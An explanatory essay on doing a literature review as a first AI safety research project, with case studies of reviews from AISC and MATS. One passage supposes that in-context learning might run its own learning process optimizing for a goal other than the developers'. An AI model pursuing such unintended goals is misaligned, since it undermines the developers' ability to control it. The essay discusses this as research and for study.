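# Writing a literature review as a first AI safety research project

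## What the advice says and how a first review is done

A literature review is a written synthesis of existing work on a question. Its author collects the relevant publications, compares them, and judges how well each one supports its conclusion. LessWrong's *Literature Reviews*, a reference page on a discussion site with a lot of writing about AI, describes such reviews as a way into the latest or most valuable research on a topic, useful to newcomers when textbooks are missing, too broad or out of date. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is a young field with few textbooks, and people who want to enter it are often advised to review one topic within it as their first project.

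Distillations and field overviews are similar to literature reviews. A distillation explains existing work, often a single paper or idea, more clearly or briefly, and its author need not decide whether the work is right. A field overview is a larger literature review that maps a whole field or its research agendas instead of one question within it. The word "survey" is ambiguous because computer scientists call a literature review a "survey paper", but in everyday use a survey is a questionnaire.

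Many newcomers do their first project in a mentorship programme. AI Safety Camp (AISC) runs online for about three months, and its teams work on projects proposed by research leads. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, and pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three months. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers), which matches students and early-career researchers with experienced ones for an intensive week in person, followed by remote work. MATS requires a larger commitment and pays participants. Its summer 2026 round advertised twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, with a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 worth of computing. A literature review is one of many possible projects in all of these programmes.

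### Why start with a review?

Advisers give three reasons for writing a literature review as a first project. It teaches the writer the subject, it lets them find out without a large commitment whether they are good at research and want to continue, and it leaves them with a finished public piece that a mentor, employer or funder can judge without knowing them.

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives the plainest version of the argument that writing a review helps one learn. It suggests writing a survey paper in one's spare time to master a topic, spot gaps and come up with research ideas. The suggestion is narrower than it sounds when people repeat it, because the guide makes it under theoretical research, for readers who want to enter academia.

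In *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* (2022), Frances Lorenz makes a related suggestion for people starting conceptual research, which is reasoning about how AI systems might behave, mostly without experiments. She advises them to write a lot, and says the easiest way to start is to summarise existing work and then extend it with their own thoughts. Lorenz drew on conversations with many alignment researchers, and the AI researcher Richard Ngo supplied the post's advice on replicating papers and edited the rest. A summary becomes a review when the writer compares several sources and says which to believe.

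Ngo's recommendations in *AGI safety career advice* (2023) depend on the kind of work. He tells people entering AI governance, which concerns the rules and institutions around AI, to pick one topic and write about it as well as read. He thinks someone with no background could add to what is known about such a topic within six months. For technical research, he wants newcomers to start working directly with models early.

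There is evidence from schools that writing about a subject helps pupils learn it. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12. All of them tested pupils before and after, though some did not assign pupils to groups at random. Writing about the material raised learning by 0.30 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, this modest gain puts the middle pupil of the writing group ahead of about 62% of the comparison group.

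The effect was similar across subjects. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through Writing* (2023), a digest for teachers, lists 0.31 for both science and social studies and 0.32 for mathematics. Argumentative writing, probably the nearest school exercise to a review, had an effect of 0.42, but that figure is based on seven studies and has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.67. Graham and colleagues found no sign that the features of the writing task changed the size of the effect, so the 0.42 is weak evidence that argumentative writing works better than other kinds.

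This finding doesn't carry over very far to an adult choosing a first research project. The subjects were school pupils, and the comparison was between lessons with writing and lessons without it. That supports writing while reading over only reading. But a newcomer's real alternative to a review is often a small experiment, and we can't learn from a school study which would teach them more.

### The review as a by-product

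Another argument is that sharing what one has learned can take little extra work. In *Suggestion*, Michael Aird (2020), posting as MichaelA, urged people in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, to publish more summaries and collections. He had noticed that they discussed useful ideas mostly in person or in scattered places, defined the same term in several ways, and sometimes reinvented each other's work. He suggested that anyone already learning about a topic write the missing summary or, if that was too much effort, post the quotes, sources or definitions they had gathered. His own collections had taken him little extra time because he was already making the notes for himself.

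In a comment below the post, Jamie Harris extended the idea to short literature reviews. He suspected that people sometimes spend 10 to 40 hours looking into a sub-topic to inform a decision of their own, and he thought that turning their notes into a review would take little extra work. His guess was about reading in general, and his own short reviews were about developing management and leadership skills. Someone who also has to learn what a neural network is will need longer. Harris also warned that a piece that looks like a literature review can make its author seem over-confident and invite criticism for low rigour, even if it includes plenty of caveats.

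Aird agreed with him, but noted that if a good review already exists, a link to it with a few notes may capture much of the value, so a new review is most useful on obscure topics or from unusual angles. Aird would have expected a solid review on how to build a high-impact research team to exist already, but then he came across a post suggesting that there was none from that angle, so gaps may be more common than a newcomer would assume.

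### Fit, and something to show

The claim that a review tests fit has less support. 80,000 Hours' *Research skills* says that trying research tells people far more than their grades will, and gives a summer research project as an example. But the first test 80,000 Hours recommends for AI safety doesn't include a review. It consists of learning some Python and the relevant mathematics, then a little deep learning and AI safety, and talking to people who know the work. 80,000 Hours also says that the best trial for many readers would be a job as a machine learning engineer outside safety. It suggests writing summaries only later, as a possible next step for people drawn to theory who have finished the basics. Another option at that stage is to spend perhaps 10 to 100 hours reading about a topic and a similar time trying to produce new ideas on it.

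Aird doesn't quite make the claim either. He wrote *Notes on EA-related research, writing, testing fit, learning, and the Forum* after calls with more than 30 people interested in things like testing their fit for research. The post lists summaries among the types of writing a person could do, and lists programmes and tips for testing fit separately.

A review can help show whether someone prefers synthesising research to doing basic research. *Testing your fit for a research career*, from Effective Thesis, an organisation that coaches students, notes that people with this preference may suit a think tank. It also reproduces a model from the physicist William Shockley, in which publishing a paper requires clearing eight hurdles. A review gives practice at several of them, such as deciding when to stop and write up, writing adequately and making good use of criticism. It gives much less practice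 at thinking of a good problem or recognising a worthwhile result of one's own. This gap matters because Shockley multiplied the abilities together, so someone who writes beautifully but never finds a problem worth solving produces very little. Someone 50% above average on all eight is about 26 times as productive as the average researcher.

Hating the exercise also proves little. In May 2020 Katarina Slama, who had recently finished a PhD, wrote a blog post, *OpenAI Scholars*, about a literature review she had just done. She says in it that literature reviews had always been her least favourite part of research. The post is also one of the more honest descriptions of how a review goes.

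SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* has the clearest statement on legible output. It says it is important for mentees and mentors to have "legible outputs", so SPAR requires a midterm and a final report from everyone and offers an optional poster session. SPAR's spring 2026 announcement describes concrete work from projects as a strong signal for future opportunities. Both statements cover all projects, including experiments, so they are arguments for finishing something rather than for writing a review in particular. But a review has one practical advantage under such a rule, because most research projects fail, as Ngo warns, while a competent review still leaves something readable at the end of three months.

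### Choosing a question and a stopping point

Slama wrote her guide as a member of OpenAI's Scholars programme because she had never found an honest recipe for a literature review. She posted the same text on LessWrong as *How to (not) do a literature review*, so the two count as one source. Her topic involved neural recordings and network architectures, not AI safety, but anyone could make the mistakes she describes.

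Her main mistake was starting without a goal. She had filled a spreadsheet with 50 papers, noting each one's main points, type of neural recording, network architecture and usefulness rating, before she realised that she hadn't asked what the review was for. It was for a project proposal, so she drafted the proposal "blind", from what she already knew, and used the gaps in the draft to decide what questions to research. A more experienced friend prompted her to ask what problem the project would solve, what nobody knew yet, and why existing methods didn't work in practice.

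Alex Lintz (2020), in *Learnings about literature review strategy from research practice sessions*, came to recommend much the same step after five sessions with other early-career researchers. In each session, three to six people spent about an hour on a quick review, 15 minutes commenting on each other's work and 45 minutes discussing method. Lintz advises writing out one's own answer first. He admits this may bias the search, but says a written bias is easier to notice than an unstated one, and the writer can then look for sources that disagree. He also advises against combining two questions into one. The sessions dealt mostly with social science, and he tells technical readers to treat the advice with caution.

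Slama recommends deciding in advance what will count as finished. A few search terms had given her 105,000 papers, and since she needs a full day to understand one properly, reading them all would have taken 288 years. She admits that she stopped when her deadline arrived. A newcomer could combine a deadline with a test of content, such as stopping when several new papers in a row add no new answer to the question.

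### Searching

Lintz's strongest advice is to search broadly before reading any paper closely. He would collect candidate papers first, reading abstracts and adjusting the search terms along the way. For a given question, one good overview might be worth a hundred loosely related articles. Search wording also matters more than people expect. In one session, "private tutoring effect" returned irrelevant papers, while "one-on-one tutoring effect" found exactly what the group wanted.

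Lintz was less keen on following citations from paper to paper, but when a commenter pointed out that searching among the papers that cite a foundational article can be very fruitful, he edited the post to say so. A reviewer can use both methods, varying the search terms until a central paper appears and then following its references backwards and its citations forwards. Lintz also recommends Connected Papers, a website that draws a graph of work related to a given paper. It sometimes misses connections, so he suggests starting it from more than one paper.

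Aird observed that the reference lists of academic papers typically leave out informal sources such as blog posts and podcasts, which can matter a lot on topics that universities have neglected. Much of the argument about AI safety appears in such sources, so a reviewer who only follows references will miss some of it.

### Recording and comparing

For each source worth keeping, the reviewer fills in one row of a table with its claim, method, result and weaknesses. The weaknesses column makes the table a review rather than a reading list, and filling it in means judging each source while the details are fresh.

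A small example review could cover how a newcomer can tell whether research suits them. It uses two sources already mentioned and *Some reflections on testing fit for research*, a first-hand account by someone who tried research on the history of social movements. None of the three is an experiment, so the method column records what the authors relied on.

| Source | Claim | Method | Result | Weakness |
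|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Try the basics and talk to people; for many, an ordinary machine learning job is the best trial | A "medium-depth" investigation, which three researchers reviewed | Rough thresholds, such as reproducing a typical paper in a few hundred hours | The thresholds show who might get an interview, not who does good research later |
| Ngo | Concrete projects with fast feedback show fit better than reading alone | His own experience of research and of advising people | Quick progress is the thing to look for | No cases or counts; a few top researchers did not share a feeling he describes as a later sign of fit |
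| *Some reflections on testing fit for research* | A trial can show a person roughly how good they might become | One person's attempt at background reading, some literature review, listing research questions and rough estimates | The author expects to be an average researcher in that domain, not a great one | One self-assessed case, which the author warns won't carry over to all research |

Reading down the columns lets us compare the sources. All three favour trying the work, but only one of the trials included any literature review, and it was mixed in with other tasks, so we can't tell what the review contributed. The method column lists no study that followed people who started in different ways. A fair conclusion, which three separate summaries would probably have missed, is that experienced people agree on trying research early, but their agreement is based on experience rather than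 measurement.

### Writing it up and having it checked

To turn the table into text, Lintz lists the possible answers to the question and puts the citations under each. He says his group never showed this to be the best method, but it does keep the writer from working through the papers one by one. He also suggests testing the draft by asking whether its author could return after a month of not thinking about the topic and carry on from it. Formal publication requires a higher standard, and a commenter on his post points to the guidance on systematic reviews, in which reviewers follow a fixed procedure for finding and selecting studies.

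The remaining step is to ask a specialist. A commenter on Slama's cross-post recommends sending the draft to collaborators and other researchers in the field, who will often name important papers it has missed, as a peer reviewer would. Slama spoke to specialists earlier in her review. She arranged informal calls with scientists in Louisiana, Greece and Australia whose papers she had found, and learned which parts of a project had been hard and which were there only because a reviewer had asked for them. These details are useful for the weakness column and don't appear in published papers.

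Newcomers may hesitate to write to strangers. Lorenz points out that asking for comments on a finished piece, with specific questions, is more concrete than asking for a call or mentorship. She adds that junior researchers are less likely to be swamped with such emails. If someone replies with comments, she advises making the changes and then writing back to say so.

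## One project that produced several reviews: automating alignment research

Literature reviews make up a small share of what people publish through these programmes. AISC's public list of outputs from its first nine editions, which began in 2018, has 84 entries. Seven of them, about 8%, are literature reviews, counting any entry whose title, team name or note describes it as a review, survey or overview of existing literature. They cover AI agents with several objectives, theories of modularity in biology, alignment research as a whole, the neuroscience of wanting and liking, the inner workings of neural networks, weak-to-strong generalization and in-context learning. The count excludes a write-up of a single paper and five entries about questionnaires, all of which have "survey" in their titles.

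The 8% figure is rough. AISC asks people to add papers and posts to the list themselves, so some work is probably missing. A team that wrote four posts has four entries, one paper appears twice, and five entries from the ninth edition are placeholders for unfinished work. The rule also depends on labels, so it excludes a report on whether writing to members of Congress influences policy, although anyone answering that question would have to read a lot of existing research.

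None of SPAR's 137 projects for spring 2026 has "literature review" in its title. A few governance projects include some reviewing. In one, mentees compare AI companies' safety frameworks to find where their risk thresholds differ, and in another they survey proposals for computing permits before modelling their own. A third project produces one-page explainers for French officials, which is closer to distillation. SPAR's projects are plans rather than finished work, so its zero isn't directly comparable to AISC's seven. Counting reviews among the research on MATS's website would mostly measure what MATS chooses to highlight.

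### A project without experiments

One project produced two of AISC's seven reviews and the write-up of a single paper. It was the only one of the 29 projects AISC offered for its 2024 edition with "literature review" in its title. Its leader, Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea, already had research experience. In *How promising is automating alignment research?*, Cirstea (2023) mentions a PhD and a postdoc in machine learning and about a year of full-time research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

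Cirstea wanted to know whether AI systems could do much of that research themselves. OpenAI had recently announced superalignment, a plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. He proposed using the plan as his main example and reviewing evidence for and against it from several fields, especially experiments on language models. The team would brainstorm which literatures might matter, search them, starting with existing reviews, and then summarise what they found and combine it in write-ups. They could repeat these steps as their focus changed. They would not run experiments of their own.

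He asked for at least four other people who could each work at least 20 hours a week, and thought the project could use up to 300 hours a week in total. Applicants needed some machine learning, the equivalent of an introductory AI safety course, basic research skills and the ability to explain things well. Those skill requirements are fairly low for a research project, though 20 hours a week is a lot for a part-time one.

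Cirstea gave two reasons for doing a review. He thought the AI safety community had neglected reviews of research from other fields, and he argued that reviewing or distilling work is often much easier than doing the same work from scratch. Reviewing surely takes less effort, since a reviewer can describe the results of training a model without retraining it. But that doesn't show that a newcomer can judge the work well, which matters because readers can't get that judgment from the original abstracts.

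Cirstea also made a much stronger case for the topic than for the effect a review would have on it. He cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus, in which the chance of human extinction by 2100 fell from 10% to 3% if OpenAI announced by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. A review could help solve those problems only indirectly, by changing what researchers and funders believed. Cirstea acknowledged that the team might miss a crucial consideration or notice it too late. He also warned that the project would matter much less if language models soon became very good at this sort of work, a risk that has grown a great deal since 2023.

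AISC lists fifteen participants besides Cirstea (eight from AISC, three from MARS and four from SPAR) and credits them with three published posts. The project's possible scope ranged from a comprehensive review of several whole fields to a review of a few papers on a narrow topic, and the posts are much closer to the less ambitious end.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Companies often train language models on people's ratings of their answers. This stops working well when people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, for example when a model that programs better than they do has written thousands of lines of code. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, studies a version of this problem in which a small model plays the part of the human. The small model labels a set of questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a larger model on those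 labels. The larger model could have learned to repeat the mistakes, but GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 when its teacher was only about as capable as GPT-2.

A member of the AISC team who posts as sevdeawesome reviewed this work in early 2024, within about two months of OpenAI's paper. The author and a teammate, Vassil Tashev, had spent "a couple weeks" reading about and discussing it. The longer of the two posted versions lists 26 sources. Nine are papers, and the rest are mostly forum posts, videos and blog posts. Four of the papers get a paragraph each. The author calls the review comprehensive, which is too strong a word for two weeks of work and nine papers. Jamie Harris warned that short reviews can seem over-confident in this way. The review also has smaller signs of haste, such as a citation of source 25 when the list's numbering stops at 24.

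sevdeawesome's verdict on OpenAI's paper is more careful. sevdeawesome did not find the results promising on their own, and thought the paper was valuable mainly for turning a problem about future superhuman systems into one that researchers can study now. The review includes a limitation that OpenAI had listed, that stronger models may get better at copying their teachers' errors. It also includes a point from its sources, that trusting a superhuman model on questions nobody can check requires a leap of faith.

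The main objection is that the larger model may have already learned the material in pre-training, the initial stage in which language models learn to predict huge amounts of text. In another paper that the team reviewed, a model trained on third-grade questions did almost as well on a college-level exam as one trained on college-level questions. The model may have picked up the college material during pre-training, and the easy questions may only have prompted it to use what it had already learned. If so, we learn less from the result about teaching a model something that no human knows.

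The easy-questions paper had already raised this objection, so it wasn't new to the review. sevdeawesome added a proposed experiment, in which researchers would train a weak model from scratch on correct answers, then train a much larger model on the weak model's predictions. The review presents this as a way round the pre-training problem, but it doesn't say whether the larger model would also start without the relevant knowledge. The knowledge that might leak is in the larger model, so training only the smaller one from scratch would change little. But if the larger model started without that knowledge, it might not be capable enough to outdo its teacher. A short pilot would probably have exposed the difficulty, but Cirstea had ruled out experiments.

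The author also separates generalizing from easy to hard questions within a subject from generalizing across subjects, and observes that existing work had mostly shown the first kind. A model that learns to answer harder mathematics questions hasn't necessarily learned to be truthful about everything. This distinction would give someone starting an experiment a clearer target than the general conclusion that weak-to-strong generalization "seems tractable". The area stayed small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that it has the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers.

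To illustrate how hard it is to evaluate research, sevdeawesome mentions in the review that the team disagreed about how useful various papers on the reading list were, but doesn't say which papers or why. A page on those disagreements might have been more valuable to readers than the summaries.

### In-context learning

A MARS participant wrote the other review under Cirstea's supervision. It covers in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. For example, given three film reviews labelled positive or negative and a fourth without a label, a model will usually label the fourth correctly. Researchers disagree about how models do this.

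Some of them explain it as Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities as evidence comes in. On this account the model met many kinds of task in its training data, and it uses the examples in the prompt to work out which one it is facing. In symbols, with *t* standing for a possible task,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | *t*, prompt) × P(*t* | prompt), summed over all *t*.

More examples make the right task more probable, so the answers improve while the weights stay fixed. Other researchers suggest that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent, the usual training method, which changes a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. On this view, the model perhaps fits a small temporary model inside its activations as it processes the prompt.

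The review covers seven papers that favour the Bayesian explanation, six on gradient descent and a few others, and it reports where they conflict. The best-known Bayesian paper, by Xie and colleagues, relied on artificial data, and later researchers found tasks that the theory couldn't explain. One influential result on gradient descent held only for linear regression. Deutch and colleagues objected that during in-context learning each layer of the network can use only what the layers below it have computed, while ordinary fine-tuning also draws on deeper layers.

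The author concluded that nobody yet knows the mechanism, and that the two explanations are compatible because they describe the model at different levels. Most of this came from the literature. For instance, other researchers had already shown that gradient descent can be interpreted as Bayesian inference. The author's contribution was to compare the papers and ask what each explanation would mean for safety. If the model only locates tasks it learned in training, in-context learning should add little new risk. If it runs its own learning process, that process might optimize for a different goal from the one the developers trained the model for, and the model would be harder to align.

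These two parts of the review don't fit together very well. If both explanations can be true of the same model, it is hard to see how one makes the model safer than the other. To show a difference in risk, the author would need to say what a model running its own learning process can do that a model locating tasks can't, and the review doesn't settle that.

A reader noticed a related problem with the author's claim that, on the Bayesian account, in-context learning would involve only concepts the model already had. The reader replied that a prompt could also lead the model to infer that it was in an unfamiliar role. The model might then work out how to fill that role by combining concepts it already had, which would amount to learning something new. The author agreed that the claim was too strong and changed the wording. This useful correction was to the author's own reasoning about safety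 rather than to the summaries of papers. The other discussion in the comments was about whether the name MARS is too similar to MATS.

### What the authors did next

*In-Context Learning*, a larger survey, followed the in-context learning review within a few months, as its author had said it would. The author describes being new to alignment, having first learned about it about 18 months earlier and then taken 12 AI safety courses and programmes alongside a master's degree. The survey sorts research on in-context learning by topic and concludes that most of it is bad for alignment, because it makes models more capable without making them safer. This conclusion depends heavily on the premise that any gain in capability increases risk unless safety improves with it. Still, the author had found a gap, since two earlier surveys covered in-context learning in general and neither focused mainly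 on alignment.

The weak-to-strong review is signed only with a handle, but the handle and AISC's team list suggest that its author is Severin Field. The review mentions in passing that leading AI researchers disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk. Field (2025) studied that disagreement in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, using a questionnaire, during a fellowship in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies. He took the safety terms he asked the experts about from two literature reviews.

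Field later became a MATS fellow and returned to the subject of Cirstea's project. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers about automating AI research. Twenty of them counted it among the most severe risks from AI.

These careers are encouraging, but we can't tell how much the reviews contributed to them. Both authors were already interested enough to join a demanding programme, and one of them took part in a dozen. They are also just two of the fifteen participants, and are easy to trace because they kept publishing. Three of the fifteen also appear on AISC's list under other projects from the same edition, so even for a single participant it would be hard to separate the review's effect from everything else.

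### Does AISC produce researchers?

Arb Research, a research consultancy, tried to measure the effect of AISC as a whole in 2024. Holton and Yagudin sent a questionnaire to past participants and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Because people with strong opinions are more likely to reply, they also looked up the careers of 101 participants from editions 4 to 6.

Of these 101, 21 had published something on AI or AI safety after the camp and nothing before it, not counting their AISC project and its follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Four of the 24 questionnaire respondents called AISC pivotal. That is 17% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all participants if nobody else felt the same way. Holton and Yagudin estimated that 5 to 10%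 of participants became researchers who would otherwise not have joined the field, and gave this range a 70% chance of being right. They put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

There are reasons to be cautious about the estimate. AISC's organisers commissioned the assessment, paid $10,000 for it, and commented on it before publication. Both of Arb's directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp. Arb declares this connection and describes Holton's investigation as independent, but the assessment also gives Leech as an example of a typical researcher that AISC produced. The figure of eight people is based on a judgement about what would have happened without the camp, since there was no comparison group. Arb also did not try to assess the quality of anyone's research.

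Holton and Yagudin did not compare literature reviews with other kinds of project. This would have been difficult because AISC's list has only three reviews from editions 4 to 6, by teams with about ten members between them. At a rate of 8%, we would expect fewer than one new researcher from a group that size. One of those members, Lucius Bushnaq, is singled out in the assessment as the most impactful of the respondents who called AISC pivotal. The review of modularity in biology that he co-wrote was only part of his work there, since his team published three other posts from the same project, including a list of ten experiments they wanted someone to run.

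## Four reviews that reached a wider readership

Arb's assessment of AISC followed people and did not grade their papers. We can also start with reviews that were read outside the programme they came from and ask who wrote them. The four below date from 2022 to 2025, and each has some link to AISC or MATS.

### Sorting the field by machine

In 2022 a newcomer to alignment had to look for research in papers, forum posts, blogs, newsletters and recorded talks. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to gather it in one place. They collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site for researchers, and 707 papers from arXiv, a free server where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Books, blogs, wikis, interview transcripts and material for comparison brought the total to more than 53 million words.

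No small team could read all that, so they sorted the forum posts and papers with software. A language model called SPECTER turned each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. These work like coordinates, and articles on similar subjects end up close together. Then a standard method called k-means divided the articles into five groups. It places five centres among the points, assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make this total small:

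Σ ‖x − c(x)‖², summed over all articles,

where x is an article's position and c(x) is the centre nearest to it.

| Label | Articles | Subject | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | 567 | AI that acts in an environment, typically trained by reward | S. Levine (55) |
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Basic concepts and formal theory | S. Armstrong (154) |
| Tool alignment | 593 | AI that turns an input into an output, such as a language model | J. Steinhardt (20) |
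| AI governance | 383 | The politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | D. Kokotajlo (21) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Working out human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them | S. Armstrong (54) |

K-means produces unnamed groups, so Kirchner and colleagues chose the labels after looking at who had written most in each group, then checked them against the most frequent words. They call the division unbiased, although they chose both the labels and the number of groups, and they concede that choosing five was partly subjective. The group sizes add up to 3,201, although the two sources contain only 2,845 articles by the paper's count. A reader could use the map to find out whom to read on value alignment, but not to decide who is right, because the paper is a field overview with hardly any judgement of the work it covers.

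The team noticed that the number of arXiv papers in their collection fell sharply after 2019 while the number of forum posts kept rising. They suspected that their search, which had extended a 2020 bibliography by hand, had missed papers. To find them, they trained a classifier, a program that scores how much a paper resembles alignment research. Their examples were the 707 alignment papers and 1,679 others that those papers cited, with a fifth held back for testing. On that fifth, the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, which means it would score a random alignment paper above a random paper of the other kind 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

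That was a hard test, because the papers that alignment researchers cite often resemble their own. The classifier also reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics. Kirchner and colleagues then ran it over arXiv's whole artificial intelligence section and kept every paper that scored above 75%. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number they started with. They chose the cutoff partly by looking at individual papers, but they don't report what share of the added papers were about alignment. Their finding that alignment papers on arXiv were increasing as fast as forum posts depends on that share.

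Still, the team published a dataset that other people can work with and built prototype tools for searching and summarising it. For someone who can program, this is a good example of a review that produces more than a written summary.

This paper is weaker as an example of what a newcomer can do. Jan Kirchner had trained as a computational neuroscientist, and two of his four co-authors listed Conjecture, an alignment company, as their affiliation. Kirchner and one co-author also had funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for this kind of work. AISC lists the paper, but the paper doesn't explain what the camp contributed. Kirchner later joined OpenAI and co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper that Cirstea's team reviewed.

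### A draft for other people to correct

*(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) draws on the reading, conversations and opinions of Thomas Larsen and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Larsen wrote about 85% of the post, mostly during the 2022 round of MATS, then called SERI MATS, with the alignment researcher John Wentworth as his mentor. The whole post took about 75 hours.

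The post covers 24 organisations, researchers and approaches. A table lists the problem each one works on, its approach and its size, and a longer entry describes the work and gives Larsen's opinion of it, and sometimes Lifland's. For instance, Larsen doubted that Anthropic's work on understanding the insides of neural networks would scale to very capable systems, because he expected larger models to be harder to interpret. He said he would change his mind if he saw an example of networks becoming easier to interpret as they grew.

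Lifland's entry on Ought, where he used to work, is even more explicit. Ought wanted developers to supervise how an AI reasons rather than the results it gets. Lifland gave a 10% chance that such systems would keep up with ordinary ones. If they did, he gave 3% to their being much safer, and if they were, 1% to Ought's building the first artificial general intelligence or strongly influencing whoever did. Together that makes

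0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 0.003%.

He says the numbers are off the cuff, but readers can use them to find where they disagree with him. One commenter objected to the last condition, arguing that every alignment group has to influence whoever builds the first such system. The authors were also open about what they didn't know. Larsen said he didn't understand the work of Sam Bowman, an academic on the list, well enough to give an opinion on it.

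Thomas and Eli expected mistakes and invited corrections, citing Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. They received many corrections. Rohin Shah of DeepMind listed eleven kinds of work by its alignment teams, and Thomas and Eli rewrote the entry to say that no single agenda described the teams' work. Another team member supplied a headcount of 20 to 25. Jesse Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, pointed out that the center did more than the foundational game theory mentioned in the summary. Adam Gleave, a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research, noticed that his organisation was missing and wrote a description, which Thomas and Eli pasted in.

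David Krueger, who ran a lab at Cambridge, called the lack of academic groups "a pretty glaring oversight". He named his own lab and those of Jacob Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Sam Bowman and Roger Grosse, among others. All of these except Grosse now have entries. In the discussion that followed, one of the authors said they had spent about two hours on academic papers and websites. They found the work quick to summarise, but its motivation was hard to work out because academic papers seldom explain how they relate to catastrophic risk. A newcomer who only reads will often have the same difficulty.

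Specialists wrote or corrected a fair amount of the finished post for free. This is much better for the writer than emailing drafts to people one at a time, but it only works if the people whose work the review covers think it is worth fixing.

Many readers did find it useful. LessWrong's moderators curated the post, picking it out for wider attention. 333 people took part in the site's vote on the best writing of 2022, and the post came 56th of the 168 on the final ballot. The year's total was 5,330 posts, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (February 2024). In March 2024, MATS linked to the post in a curriculum on AI safety strategy. By then the information was old, since the authors had last updated it in October 2022. They had never promised to keep it current.

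Larsen was the closest to a newcomer among the lead authors of these four reviews, and his post is the best evidence here for the advice. But he had a mentor, a summer among other MATS participants, and a co-author who had worked at one of the organisations in the post, all of which someone working alone would lack. By December 2023, when Pour (2023) interviewed him for the podcast episode *Technical alignment overview w/ Thomas Larsen*, he was Director for Strategy at the Center for AI Policy in Washington. The episode opens with the 75-hour overview, so people still knew him for it more than a year later. In 2025 he, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop.

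### Two technical surveys

The other two reviews each cover one area of research. Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves wrote *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), about attempts to reverse-engineer what a trained neural network computes. They define the basic terms, sort the methods, and ask how much this work helps with safety. One of their worries is that understanding models better could also make them more capable. The review passed peer review at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, an established journal.

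The paper is also one of the seven reviews on AISC's list of outputs, but its listing there is weak evidence that the work was done at the camp. Its only two authors were both at the University of Amsterdam, Bereska as a doctoral student and Gavves as a professor, and a long review is a normal part of a doctorate. The camp may have given Bereska a start or some early readers, but the listing doesn't separate its contribution from the university's. The finished paper shouldn't be counted as a camp project, still less as a newcomer's.

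The survey of representation engineering by Łukasz Bartoszcze and colleagues belongs more clearly to the camp. AI Safety Camp (2025) names seven team members, with Bartoszcze first, which usually marks the project's leader. Representation engineering looks for a concept such as honesty in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In its simplest form, researchers run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, some honest and some dishonest, and subtract the averages:

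v = average activation on honest prompts − average activation on dishonest prompts.

The result, v, is a direction that stands for honesty. Researchers can check how far a new activation h points along it, which may help to detect a lie, or add a multiple of it to steer the model:

h′ = h + αv.

A larger α pushes harder towards honesty, but it can also damage the model's other abilities.

The team set out to put the field's goals and methods into one formal framework. They compared the approach with alternatives, including rewriting the prompt, retraining the model and mechanistic interpretability. They also listed its drawbacks, such as worse performance and extra computing time, and proposed an agenda for further research. A comparison like this helps readers choose between methods, because researchers introducing a technique have an obvious reason to dwell on its strengths.

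AI Safety Camp lists the members' names but not their backgrounds, and people on a camp team aren't necessarily newcomers. Cirstea, who led the team, had already completed a doctorate and a postdoc. The survey shows that a camp team can write a technical review on a specialised subject, but it is weaker evidence about whether a first-time researcher could have written it without experienced help.

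### The reviews that nobody noticed

These four reviews are included because people noticed them, so we can't use them to judge how a typical review does. If 200 newcomers each wrote a review and two became well known, someone who studied only those two would see two successes and learn nothing about the other 198. To estimate the chance of success, we would need a list of everyone who wrote a review, and nobody has one.

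Some less successful reviews appear among the posts that link to Thomas and Eli's overview. On LessWrong, where points are based on readers' votes, *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* (November 2022) had 42 points and *A Brief Overview of AI Safety/Alignment Orgs, Fields, Researchers, and Resources for ML Researchers* (February 2023) had 18. The first *Shallow Review*, from later in 2023, had 348. These counts date from 2025 or later, when all three posts had been up for more than a year. The two low-scoring posts appear in this list only because they linked to a popular post, and a review that neither scored well nor linked to one would be even harder to find.

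Points measure attention rather than quality, and a review with 18 points may have taught its author as much as one with 348. The selection problem therefore matters less for newcomers who want to learn or test their fit, but it matters a great deal for those who hope to have something to show. A newcomer who expects the reception Larsen got is forecasting from one of the luckiest cases.

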